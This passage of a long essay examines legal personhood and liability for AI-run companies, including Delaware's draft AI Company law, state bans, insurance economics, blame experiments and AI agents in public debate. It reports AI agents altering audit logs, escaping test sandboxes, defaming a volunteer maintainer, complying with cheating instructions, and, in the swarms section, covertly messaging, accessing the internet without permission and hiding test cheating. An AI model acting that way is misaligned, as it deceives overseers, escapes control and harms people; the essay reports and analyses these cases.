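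Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 that started work on a trial of AI in corporate governance. The resulting draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Unlike the memberless company that Bayern described, an AIC would always have a single member, roughly an owner, who could be a human or another company. An AI agent would manage the company, which would need no board, executives or employees. The AI could negotiate contracts, hold property and go to court in the company's name.

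The member would have to give the AIC enough capital at the start and keep it adequately funded. In return, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member would lose this protection by letting the capital fall too low or by using the company to break the law or commit fraud. A member who funded the company properly and then left it alone would presumably stay protected even if the AI broke the law on its own initiative.

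Before an artificial intelligence company (AIC) started work, somebody would have to build limits on its activities into the AI, which would check each planned action against them. The AI would also keep a detailed log for a lawyer to review. The company would have to tell the businesses it dealt with that it was an AIC. It could not engage in banking or, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), deal with the general public.

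The log is the least convincing of these controls. Fasken mentions recent incidents in which AI agents altered records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. A log is much better evidence if a separate system records it and the manager cannot edit it. The draft also contains presumptions about what the AI knew and what consequences it intended. These might allow a court to address intent without deciding whether software has a mind, but Fasken is unsure how they would work in practice.

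The trial would last thirty months. A committee of state officials would choose the companies, most tests would end after twenty-four months, and the law would expire thirty-six months after it passed unless the legislature extended it. Officials call this a regulatory sandbox. The name became awkward in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, the sealed computer systems used to test them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the draft, told WHYY that the two kinds of sandbox are as different as "a firewall and a fire code". He is right that the terms differ, but fire codes are based on knowledge of how fires spread, whereas background material written by executives of Norm AI, which is helping Delaware with the plan, acknowledges that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

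Supporters of the draft say AI will run businesses whatever Delaware does, perhaps from countries beyond the reach of American regulators, and that a trial would at least show the state how such businesses behave before it writes permanent rules. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", since an ordinary company can already use AI. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, replied that the aim was to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

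A small trial with selected companies is a cautious way to gather evidence, especially if they never deal with consumers. But selected companies watched by officials may behave much better than those that register later, once anybody can set one up. Patibanda-Sanchez has also indicated that the revenue AICs could bring in is part of the reason for the proposal, which makes it less certain that Delaware would end a trial that attracted many companies but protected the public badly.

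### A letter from Congress

On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer. He feared that AICs might protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also worried about regulatory capture, in which businesses shape the rules to keep out competitors.

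The second worry was how Delaware had developed the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez had announced it in a July article she wrote with John Nay, chief executive of Norm AI, which sells AI legal services. Her department would not tell WHYY whether the state was paying the company. Delaware Public Media later found a $10,000 payment for consulting in September. Comer demanded documents going back to January 2025, including officials' chats with AI systems, and set a deadline of 9 November.

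Meyer first responded publicly three days after the letter, questioning its timing. He asked why a congressman from Kentucky was writing to him five days before an election, and said Delaware would wait for "the political winds" to die down and then do what was right for its people. Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative on the subcommittee, addressed the letter's substance. She said the subcommittee's members had spent a lot of time making sure the draft would not harm anyone in Delaware, and pointed to the log and its review by a lawyer.

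Some of the doubts come from Meyer's own party. Frank Burns, another Democratic state representative, thinks the protection for owners would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also fears that Congress might respond by taking over company law, which states have traditionally written, and that this could destroy Delaware's business of registering companies. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Comer has warned of federal legislation if Delaware's answers do not satisfy him. Federal law could override a state's rules on AICs, but another state's ban on AI personhood could not stop Delaware from creating them.

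At the end of October, Delaware's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to Meyer or the legislature. Legislators return in January 2027 and may consider the draft then.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Under Idaho's statute, artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and the same rule applies to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excludes AI from its general definition of a person. Utah forbids government bodies to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, and the ban also covers land, plants and bodies of water. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned with rivers and lakes as with software. Brakel wrote in June 2026 that legislators in several states had moved to prohibit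 AI personhood.

These laws would probably not stop an AI from managing a company. In both the Argentine bill and the Delaware draft, the legal person is the company, and the AI only runs it. A court in Idaho could therefore allow an AIC to sue over an unpaid bill without granting personhood to its software. American states also generally recognise companies formed in other states, so Idaho would probably need a further law to keep AICs out. Utah's ban on recognising personhood would be slightly easier to use against AICs, since a lawyer might argue that a company with an AI manager and no staff is in effect the AI itself. But Utah's list does not include companies, and the argument would be harder to make if the AIC had a human owner who had to keep it funded.

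Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would be more effective. It would deny AI personhood and also forbid an AI to own property or to serve as a director, officer or manager of a company. The ban on those roles means the bill would cover an AIC formed in Ohio. Legislators who want humans to remain in charge of companies would need a similar rule, and would have to decide whether it applied to companies formed elsewhere that do business in their state.

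People who think AI systems may deserve rights object to the bans for a different reason. The United Foundation for AI Rights, a campaign group, has compared the bans to laws that once denied women the vote. The comparison holds only if AI systems have interests of their own, as women plainly do. The bans in Idaho and Utah make no exception for an AI that turns out to be conscious, but a later legislature could repeal them.

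In the June 2026 Voters' Voice Poll, conducted by the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights with the news outlet The Center Square, 77% of American voters wanted AI to remain a tool. Brakel reports that the opposing answer was that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for "legal rights or personhood". 12% of voters chose neither.

Opponents of AI personhood can fairly cite the result against proposals to give AI rights for the AI's own sake. It is less useful for judging the Argentine and Delaware plans, because the poll's wording groups all rights together and does not mention companies. Some who want AI to remain a tool might still accept an AI manager if a human owned the company and could replace it. Others among the 77% might be appalled that the human could let the AI run the company alone. Pollsters would learn more by describing an AIC and asking who should pay when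 it does harm.

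## Who bears the cost and the blame when an AI entity does harm

Under both the Argentine bill and the Delaware draft, a company run by AI would normally use its own assets to pay for the harm it did. If those assets are too small, the company is judgment-proof, so the victim is not fully compensated and the company has less reason to prevent the harm.

### Why a company with little money takes less care

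Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and better testing would cut that chance to 1% at a cost of $50,000 a year. The expected annual loss would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, so the testing would be worth $100,000 a year to society, twice what it costs.

A company with $1 million in assets gains much less from the testing. It can lose only its $1 million, so its expected payment falls from $20,000 to $10,000. It would be spending $50,000 to save $10,000, and does better to skip the tests. If A is the amount the company stands to lose, testing pays only when

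(0.02 − 0.01) × A > $50,000

The company therefore needs more than $5 million at stake.

The same limit can make a harmful business profitable. Suppose the agent earns $120,000 a year, but testing it and the harm still expected after testing cost a total of $150,000 a year. Society would be better off if nobody ran it. But the company can skip the tests, expect to pay $20,000 in damages and keep the other $100,000. An established firm might still test its agents to protect its reputation, which a company set up last week doesn't have.

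Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, examined two common remedies. Under the first, a government could require the company to hold more than $5 million, which would make the testing worthwhile. But this would also exclude some people who have less money but a good use for an agent. For example, a founder with $1 million could not run an agent that earned $400,000 a year, even though it would be worth running without tests.

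That founder could instead buy insurance for the whole $10 million. An insurer that could check the testing would charge about $100,000 a year for a tested agent and $200,000 for an untested one, so the founder would test. An insurer that couldn't check would have to charge the same for both, and the founder, with the $1 million no longer at risk, would gain nothing by testing. Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can check it and weaken it when they can't. AI agents probably fall in between, because an insurer can ask for test records and logs but will struggle to judge how an agent that passed its tests will behave in a new situation.

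Some precautions, such as spending limits and off-switches for AI agents, reduce the size of an accident instead of its likelihood. Suppose an automatic cut-off would stop the agent early and reduce the loss from $10 million to $4 million. The company with $1 million loses everything in either case, so the cut-off saves it nothing. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, show that when care affects the size of the harm, it can be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity.

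### Many small companies running one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank applies this reasoning to AI persons in *Personhood for AI Entities*, which Solum (2026) recommends in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats personhood as a grant of limited liability. Because an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, an owner can split one business among many entities and keep little money in each.

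Suppose a regulator requires $600,000 of capital for each agent, and an owner has ten agents like the one above. If one company runs all ten, it has $6 million available to pay for any accident. Testing then saves the company about $60,000 per agent, which is enough to justify the tests. If the owner gives each agent its own company, the total capital is the same, but testing saves each company only $6,000. Putting three agents in each company would raise the saving to about $18,000 per agent, still far less than the tests cost. Zucca likewise finds that entities with a few units each keep most of the protection from liability.

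The companies may also all run on the same model. Insurance works because accidents rarely happen all at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss, can expect about ten claims a year and needs about $100,000 from each client to pay them. If that risk came from one defect that made all the agents fail together, the insurer would on average have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other, a hundred times its yearly premiums.

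The developer can reduce the risk of a defect in the model, while the owners can do little about it. Suppose $45 million of safety work would halve the yearly chance of the shared failure, from 1% to 0.5%, and so reduce the expected harm by $50 million. A developer that had to pay for 5% of the harm would save only $2.5 million, so it would not do the work unless its share rose above 90%. Other precautions will cost even closer to the value of the harm they prevent, so the developer would need to bear an even larger share to take them. This helps explain Zucca's conclusion that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, Zucca would make it pay for all the harm its defects cause, presumably because customers would not pay extra for safety they could not see.

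The 5% comes from securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca compares the developer to the lender and the victims to investors who have no way to price the risk they carry. Zucca accepts that the 5% rule serves a different purpose, but the comparison shows how little of the risk such rules leave with the party that created it.

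Capital rules can also fail to reward developers for making rare disasters less likely. Insurance regulators may require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared failure with a yearly chance of 0.4% could fall outside that limit. A developer that cut the chance to 0.1% would prevent a great deal of expected harm but might have to hold as much capital as before.

### What each remedy would repair

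Insurance would pay the victims of isolated accidents, and would encourage care if insurers could check for it. It would help much less if many AI entities failed at once, because the insurer might go bankrupt. Capital requirements would give each company something to lose, but only if owners could not avoid them by splitting the business.

Zucca would counter splitting by adding up liability across all entities under common control, which would put the full $6 million at risk again in the example of the ten agents. Unlimited liability would go further than Arbel and colleagues propose for the A-corp by exposing the owner's savings in every case, but few people would then set up an AI person. If an AI has no owner, Fagan suggests that strict liability could make its parent responsible for what it does. All three approaches depend on finding the person behind the AI, and none would give a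 developer a reason to fix a shared defect.

The law could hold developers liable for harm their AI does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. They trace one argument for such rules to a 1944 opinion by Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California, who wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. But a $10 billion failure could still bankrupt a developer, so Zucca would require developers to hold capital to cover such losses. A developer that gives its model away may have little capital to hold. Developer liability also wouldn't deter an owner who gave a sound model a harmful task, so the law would still need to hold owners liable.

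None of these remedies requires the AI to be a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that combining personhood with safeguards such as compulsory insurance would substantially restructure the law. The AI's own reserve would matter most when a court could find neither an owner nor a developer.

### Cheating through a machine

People also avoid doing wrong because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether handing a task to a machine weakens this restraint (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had a program report for them.

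Participants' honesty depended heavily on how they instructed the program. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the program. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to spell out the lie. An owner who tells an AI manager to maximise profit is much like a participant with the dial.

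But people were not clearly more dishonest when delegating to a machine than when delegating to a human. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both, and did not ask the machines to cheat more than the humans. In a similar experiment about tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they intended humans to declare.

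Humans and machines differed much more in how often they obeyed. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, humans complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though they earned more by complying. Language models complied in about 60% of cases in the tax experiment and 95% in the die experiment. Adding an explicit ban to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but the ban had to name the specific form of cheating. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may refuse more often, although GPT-4, the oldest tested, responded best to warnings.

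Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The same paper cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, so the effect seems to depend on the task. None of this research gave the machine legal status. If a vague instruction already makes cheating feel easier, people would presumably be more tempted to cheat if the machine were a legal person that also took over the debts.

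### Does blaming the machine let its maker off?

An owner might also hope that people will blame the AI. This helps the owner only if people then blame the owner less.

People want to punish machines, though less than they want to punish humans. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine and war, and repeated the study with 244 more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the desire to punish averaged 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for AI programs and robots. Participants generally doubted that punishment would deter a machine, and they opposed letting it own the assets it would need to pay compensation, so their wish to punish AI did not mean they supported AI personhood.

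In the same study, participants held a supervisor less responsible if the AI had acted completely autonomously, but held other humans, such as the manufacturer, more responsible.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also found signs that people look beyond the machine for someone to blame. They told 513 Americans about a farm manager called Jarvis, who used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. If people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They even blamed a robot that had known of the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people search for a human who is really responsible. However, they did not ask about any such human, and whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot had a small overall effect on blame.

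*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found some evidence of scapegoating. In one experiment, 101 people divided the blame in a case where an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Describing the AI as a fun-loving guitarist called Tony raised its share of the blame from 5.8% to 10.2%, while the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's blame separately. A humanlike AI again received more blame, but blame for the company did not fall.

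Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also used separate ratings, from 0 to 100. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, and the AI hacked bank accounts to do it. The average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. In a second experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. A later experiment with 160 people added a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants held the developer highly responsible and blamed the user less than in the earlier experiment, but judgments of the AI hardly changed.

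Another of Carro and Lagnado's results resembles Zucca's argument about splitting a business. Blame for the user who had only asked for money was 28 when they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, and 50 when they described it as a single system. The two figures come from different experiments with separate participants, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, it suggests that dividing an AI system could reduce its user's blame as well as its owner's liability.

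*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), however, found that people blamed a human more when the human worked with an AI. In its four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, a bank employee and a teammate made a harmful mistake over loans, and nobody could tell which of them had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points out of 100 higher when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human, even when they had to imagine being the employee. They seemed to reason that the AI had little autonomy, so the human must have been in charge. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the effect might weaken if the law presented the AI as an independent person.

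Following an AI's advice may not be much of an excuse either. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could use points worth real money to punish people who had acted selfishly, and they punished equally whether those people's advice had come from an AI or a human.

The maker of an AI therefore rarely escaped blame in these experiments, and the clearest exception appeared only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%. Results for people working with the AI are more mixed, since the AI's autonomy reduced blame for supervisors and users but increased it for bank employees. None of the studies told participants that the AI was a legal person whom a court had already punished. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that punishing developers may not satisfy people who want the AI itself to suffer for what it did. If punishing the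 AI did satisfy them, they might lose interest in pursuing the developer, which is what Bryson and her co-authors fear.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

In American injury trials, jurors often divide the fault in percentages, which the judge uses to work out who pays. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI, and the company that had deployed it. About 36% put some blame on the AI in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

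Three participants each first assigned 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways. The table applies their answers to a $100,000 injury, assuming that the victim loses compensation in proportion to their fault and that each defendant pays only its own share. The last row shows what would happen if the AI were a legal person with no money.

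| What happens to the AI's 15% | Deployer pays | User pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes all of it | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| All three take more, roughly in proportion | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 |
| The victim and user take more, the deployer less | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| The AI keeps it but cannot pay | $40,000 | $35,000 | $75,000 |

All participants learned that the AI could not be at fault. In 73% of the 97 cases where a participant had blamed the AI, they then moved at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Much of this came from participants increasing everyone else's share proportionally, as in the second row. After allowing for that, the figure was 27%. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many participants would have changed their answers anyway.

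Refusing to treat an AI as a person does not guarantee that its deployer will pay for the harm it does. If the AI were a person, it would bear its share of the fault. That would protect the user, but the victim would not be compensated for that share unless the AI had assets or insurance.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that the victim could collect the whole award from either the deployer or the user. When the researchers explained rules of this kind to participants and showed them the amounts at stake, few participants changed their findings enough to alter which rule applied. Real jurors might therefore accept such a rule without adjusting their findings to avoid it.

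A court could also attribute an AI's fault to its deployer, as it does an employee's fault to the employer. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the 60% threshold at which the state makes a defendant liable for the whole loss. The employee was a legal person, so making an AI a legal person would not by itself prevent a court from doing the same. The deployer would avoid this liability only if the law that created the AI person also exempted everyone else from liability for the AI's share.

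## What AI speakers have done to public debate so far

A jury can't move an AI's share of the blame to whoever deployed it if nobody knows who that was, which can happen in public debate. In February 2026 an AI agent attacked a real person online, much as the imaginary agent in the town attacked the councillor, and for days nobody could say who was running it.

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. He rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then searched through his past contributions and published a post about him on its own blog. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and included some invented claims.

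The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for setting up AI agents. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator eventually wrote to him anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it beforehand. Most of the operator's instructions were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some lines had appeared.

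Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a human was posing as an agent. His best evidence is a record of the agent's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. But it's impossible to tell from the record what messages the operator sent during that time, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part.

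The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. It stopped only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The Canadian law firm Bennett Jones writes in *When AI Speaks For Itself* (2026) that people who design, deploy or control an agent may be liable when it defames somebody. However, a victim who wants to sue them needs to know who they are.

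Shambaugh contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered the story. Its reporter used AI and published quotations that Shambaugh had never said. The site admitted this, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh presents this as an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to criticise and the site had a reputation to win back. The agent had no such reputation, yet Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of commenters took its side, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

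### Invented witnesses on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers ran the accounts without telling its moderators or users.

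Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, and another model compared them and chose one. They also report that in one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

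Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own, and in 64.7% it relied on supposed personal experience. Readers cannot check such claims the way they could check a figure in a council's accounts.

The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters at earning deltas. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every thirteen. The researchers withdrew the draft, and the released comments aren't labeled by the version of the system that wrote them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from better arguments and how much from invented personal histories. A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, since a user may award one for a clever point and then forget it.

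The researchers said they had read every comment before it appeared, to check that it was harmless. So humans had approved the false identities, but it was hard to establish who was answerable. The researchers stayed anonymous, saying they feared reprisals. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* it said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to follow Reddit's rules.

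Reddit banned the accounts and, as 404 Media reported, prepared formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers apologised, and the university promised to consult online communities before approving similar experiments. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said she would have required the moderators' permission and let users withdraw their data afterwards.

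### A network for AI agents

Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 humans behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. A Wiz researcher wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the site could not distinguish an AI from a human running a script.

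*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much the agents did by themselves. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a human can prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average four hours, but give a result well above 1.

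Of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human influence. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the themes that made Moltbook famous, and none had clearly started with an autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, produced about a third of all comments.

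Timing is an indirect measure of human involvement. An agent may post irregularly because its server fails, and a human can tell an agent what to write the next time it wakes on schedule. Shambaugh cites Li's study as an estimate of humans "masquerading as bots", but irregular timing doesn't show whether a human typed a post or told an agent to write it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe the religions and economies on Moltbook as spontaneous, which Li's results make doubtful. Both studies found little real conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only 4.1% of interactions were mutual and 88.8% of comments were shallow. They also counted 21 posts friendly to humans for every hostile one, so the alarming screenshots were unrepresentative.

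Meta bought Moltbook in March. According to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*, the site's earlier rules had leaned towards making the agents liable. The new rules give agents no legal standing and make each user "solely responsible" for what their agents do. Each post therefore has a registered user who must answer for it, although someone else might have written it while the database was open.

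### Comments sent to regulators

Before an American agency changes its rules, it usually has to invite comments from the public. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7.7 million under invented names. The broadband industry had funded a campaign that produced another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to this.

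No language model wrote those comments, and many could be detected because they repeated the same text. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, showed that AI could produce comments without this repetition. He used an early language model to send 1,001 comments, more than half of the total submitted, to a federal website about Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments, so they had no effect on the decision.

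In 2025, southern California's air quality regulator was considering rules to move households away from gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, and that the regulator's board voted the rules down. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and a few replied that they had not sent one. The sample was too small to show how many messages were false, and the board might have rejected the rules anyway, since businesses were also lobbying against them.

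In the net neutrality case, the marketing firms that supplied the fake comments paid millions of dollars in penalties. The broadband companies that funded the campaign escaped penalties because investigators did not find that they had known about the fraud, which their contractors had carried out. A company that tells an AI agent to "generate public support" could also claim that it did not know about any fraud. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, vague instructions of this kind made cheating easier.

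### How well AI persuades

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured their opinions before and after.

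Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These percentages compare one AI with another, not the share of participants who changed their minds. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

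This is a problem for the argument that public speech serves listeners no matter who the speaker is, because the most persuasive model is also likely to give listeners more false information.

Experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in Nature the same month, give a better idea of the effect on voters. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were about ten points. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims. A model that could not use facts was much less persuasive.

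Personalisation may matter more in a debate than in an ordinary conversation. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues in which people who debated a model with access to their personal details changed their attitudes more than people who debated a human. Without those details, the model had less of an advantage. But if Hackenburg and colleagues are right about ordinary conversations, the profiles that angered Reddit's users may have contributed little to the Zurich accounts' success.

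In all these experiments, researchers recruited the participants and asked them to spend time on a conversation. Outside an experiment, a voter who dislikes politics can leave the conversation. The Zurich study is closer to ordinary debate, although people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to change their minds. None of this research shows that AI speakers have decided an election.

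### A forecast about swarms

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in Science in January 2026 by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, describes a possible future use of AI swarms, which are groups of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal and adjust their messages as people respond. One operator might use thousands of these agents to join online communities and slowly create the impression that most members hold a certain view. Older bot networks were fairly easy to detect because they repeated the same messages, but each agent in a swarm could write in its own style.

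The article is a forecast by researchers from several fields and does not report an attack of this kind. Moltbook offers little support for the forecast, because the agents there seldom replied to each other and the site's most productive group of accounts behaved like an old-fashioned bot network.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can coordinate when they have a reason to. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described one case at a congressional event in October. Mehta said that during a training run at OpenAI between May and July, agents turned a tool for installing software into a message board and used it to share information. He said they later got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to hide that they had cheated on a test,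 not to influence voters, but secret communication is a large part of what a swarm would need to do.

### Do people stop trusting one another?

If people know that some speakers are artificial, they may begin to doubt the human ones. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested a similar effect in 2019 with Airbnb host profiles. Participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they believed that AI or humans had written all the profiles. When they believed that AI had written some and humans the rest, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected were AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect.

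The result matters for public debate because most forums now mix humans and AIs, and people are bad at telling them apart. Jaidka and Ahmed cite several studies in which readers struggled to distinguish AI text from human text. Live Science reports that, according to the Zurich researchers, users of r/ChangeMyView "never raised concerns" that the accounts might be AI. People will therefore often suspect the wrong person. This happened in a small way under one of Shambaugh's posts, where someone advertised software for agents in a comment and readers dismissed it as the work of an AI. Another commenter objected that they had no proof and were defaming a human.

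Still, choosing a holiday flat is quite different from deciding whom to believe about a councillor. After the Zurich study came to light, Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. To answer her, researchers would have to compare how people used the forum before and after the announcement. The angry comments under the announcement are not enough, because they came from people who cared enough to stay and argue.

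Distrust can also benefit a speaker who has been caught. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues showed participants reports of scandals involving real politicians. When a politician dismissed the story as misinformation, supporters and some others were more willing to back the politician than if he or she had said nothing. The tactic worked against text reports but largely failed against video. This partly supports Ohly's worry that speakers will disown their words by blaming a machine, though the politicians in these experiments blamed misinformation in general. As fake videos improve, politicians may find it easier to dismiss real ones.

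### AI that helps people agree

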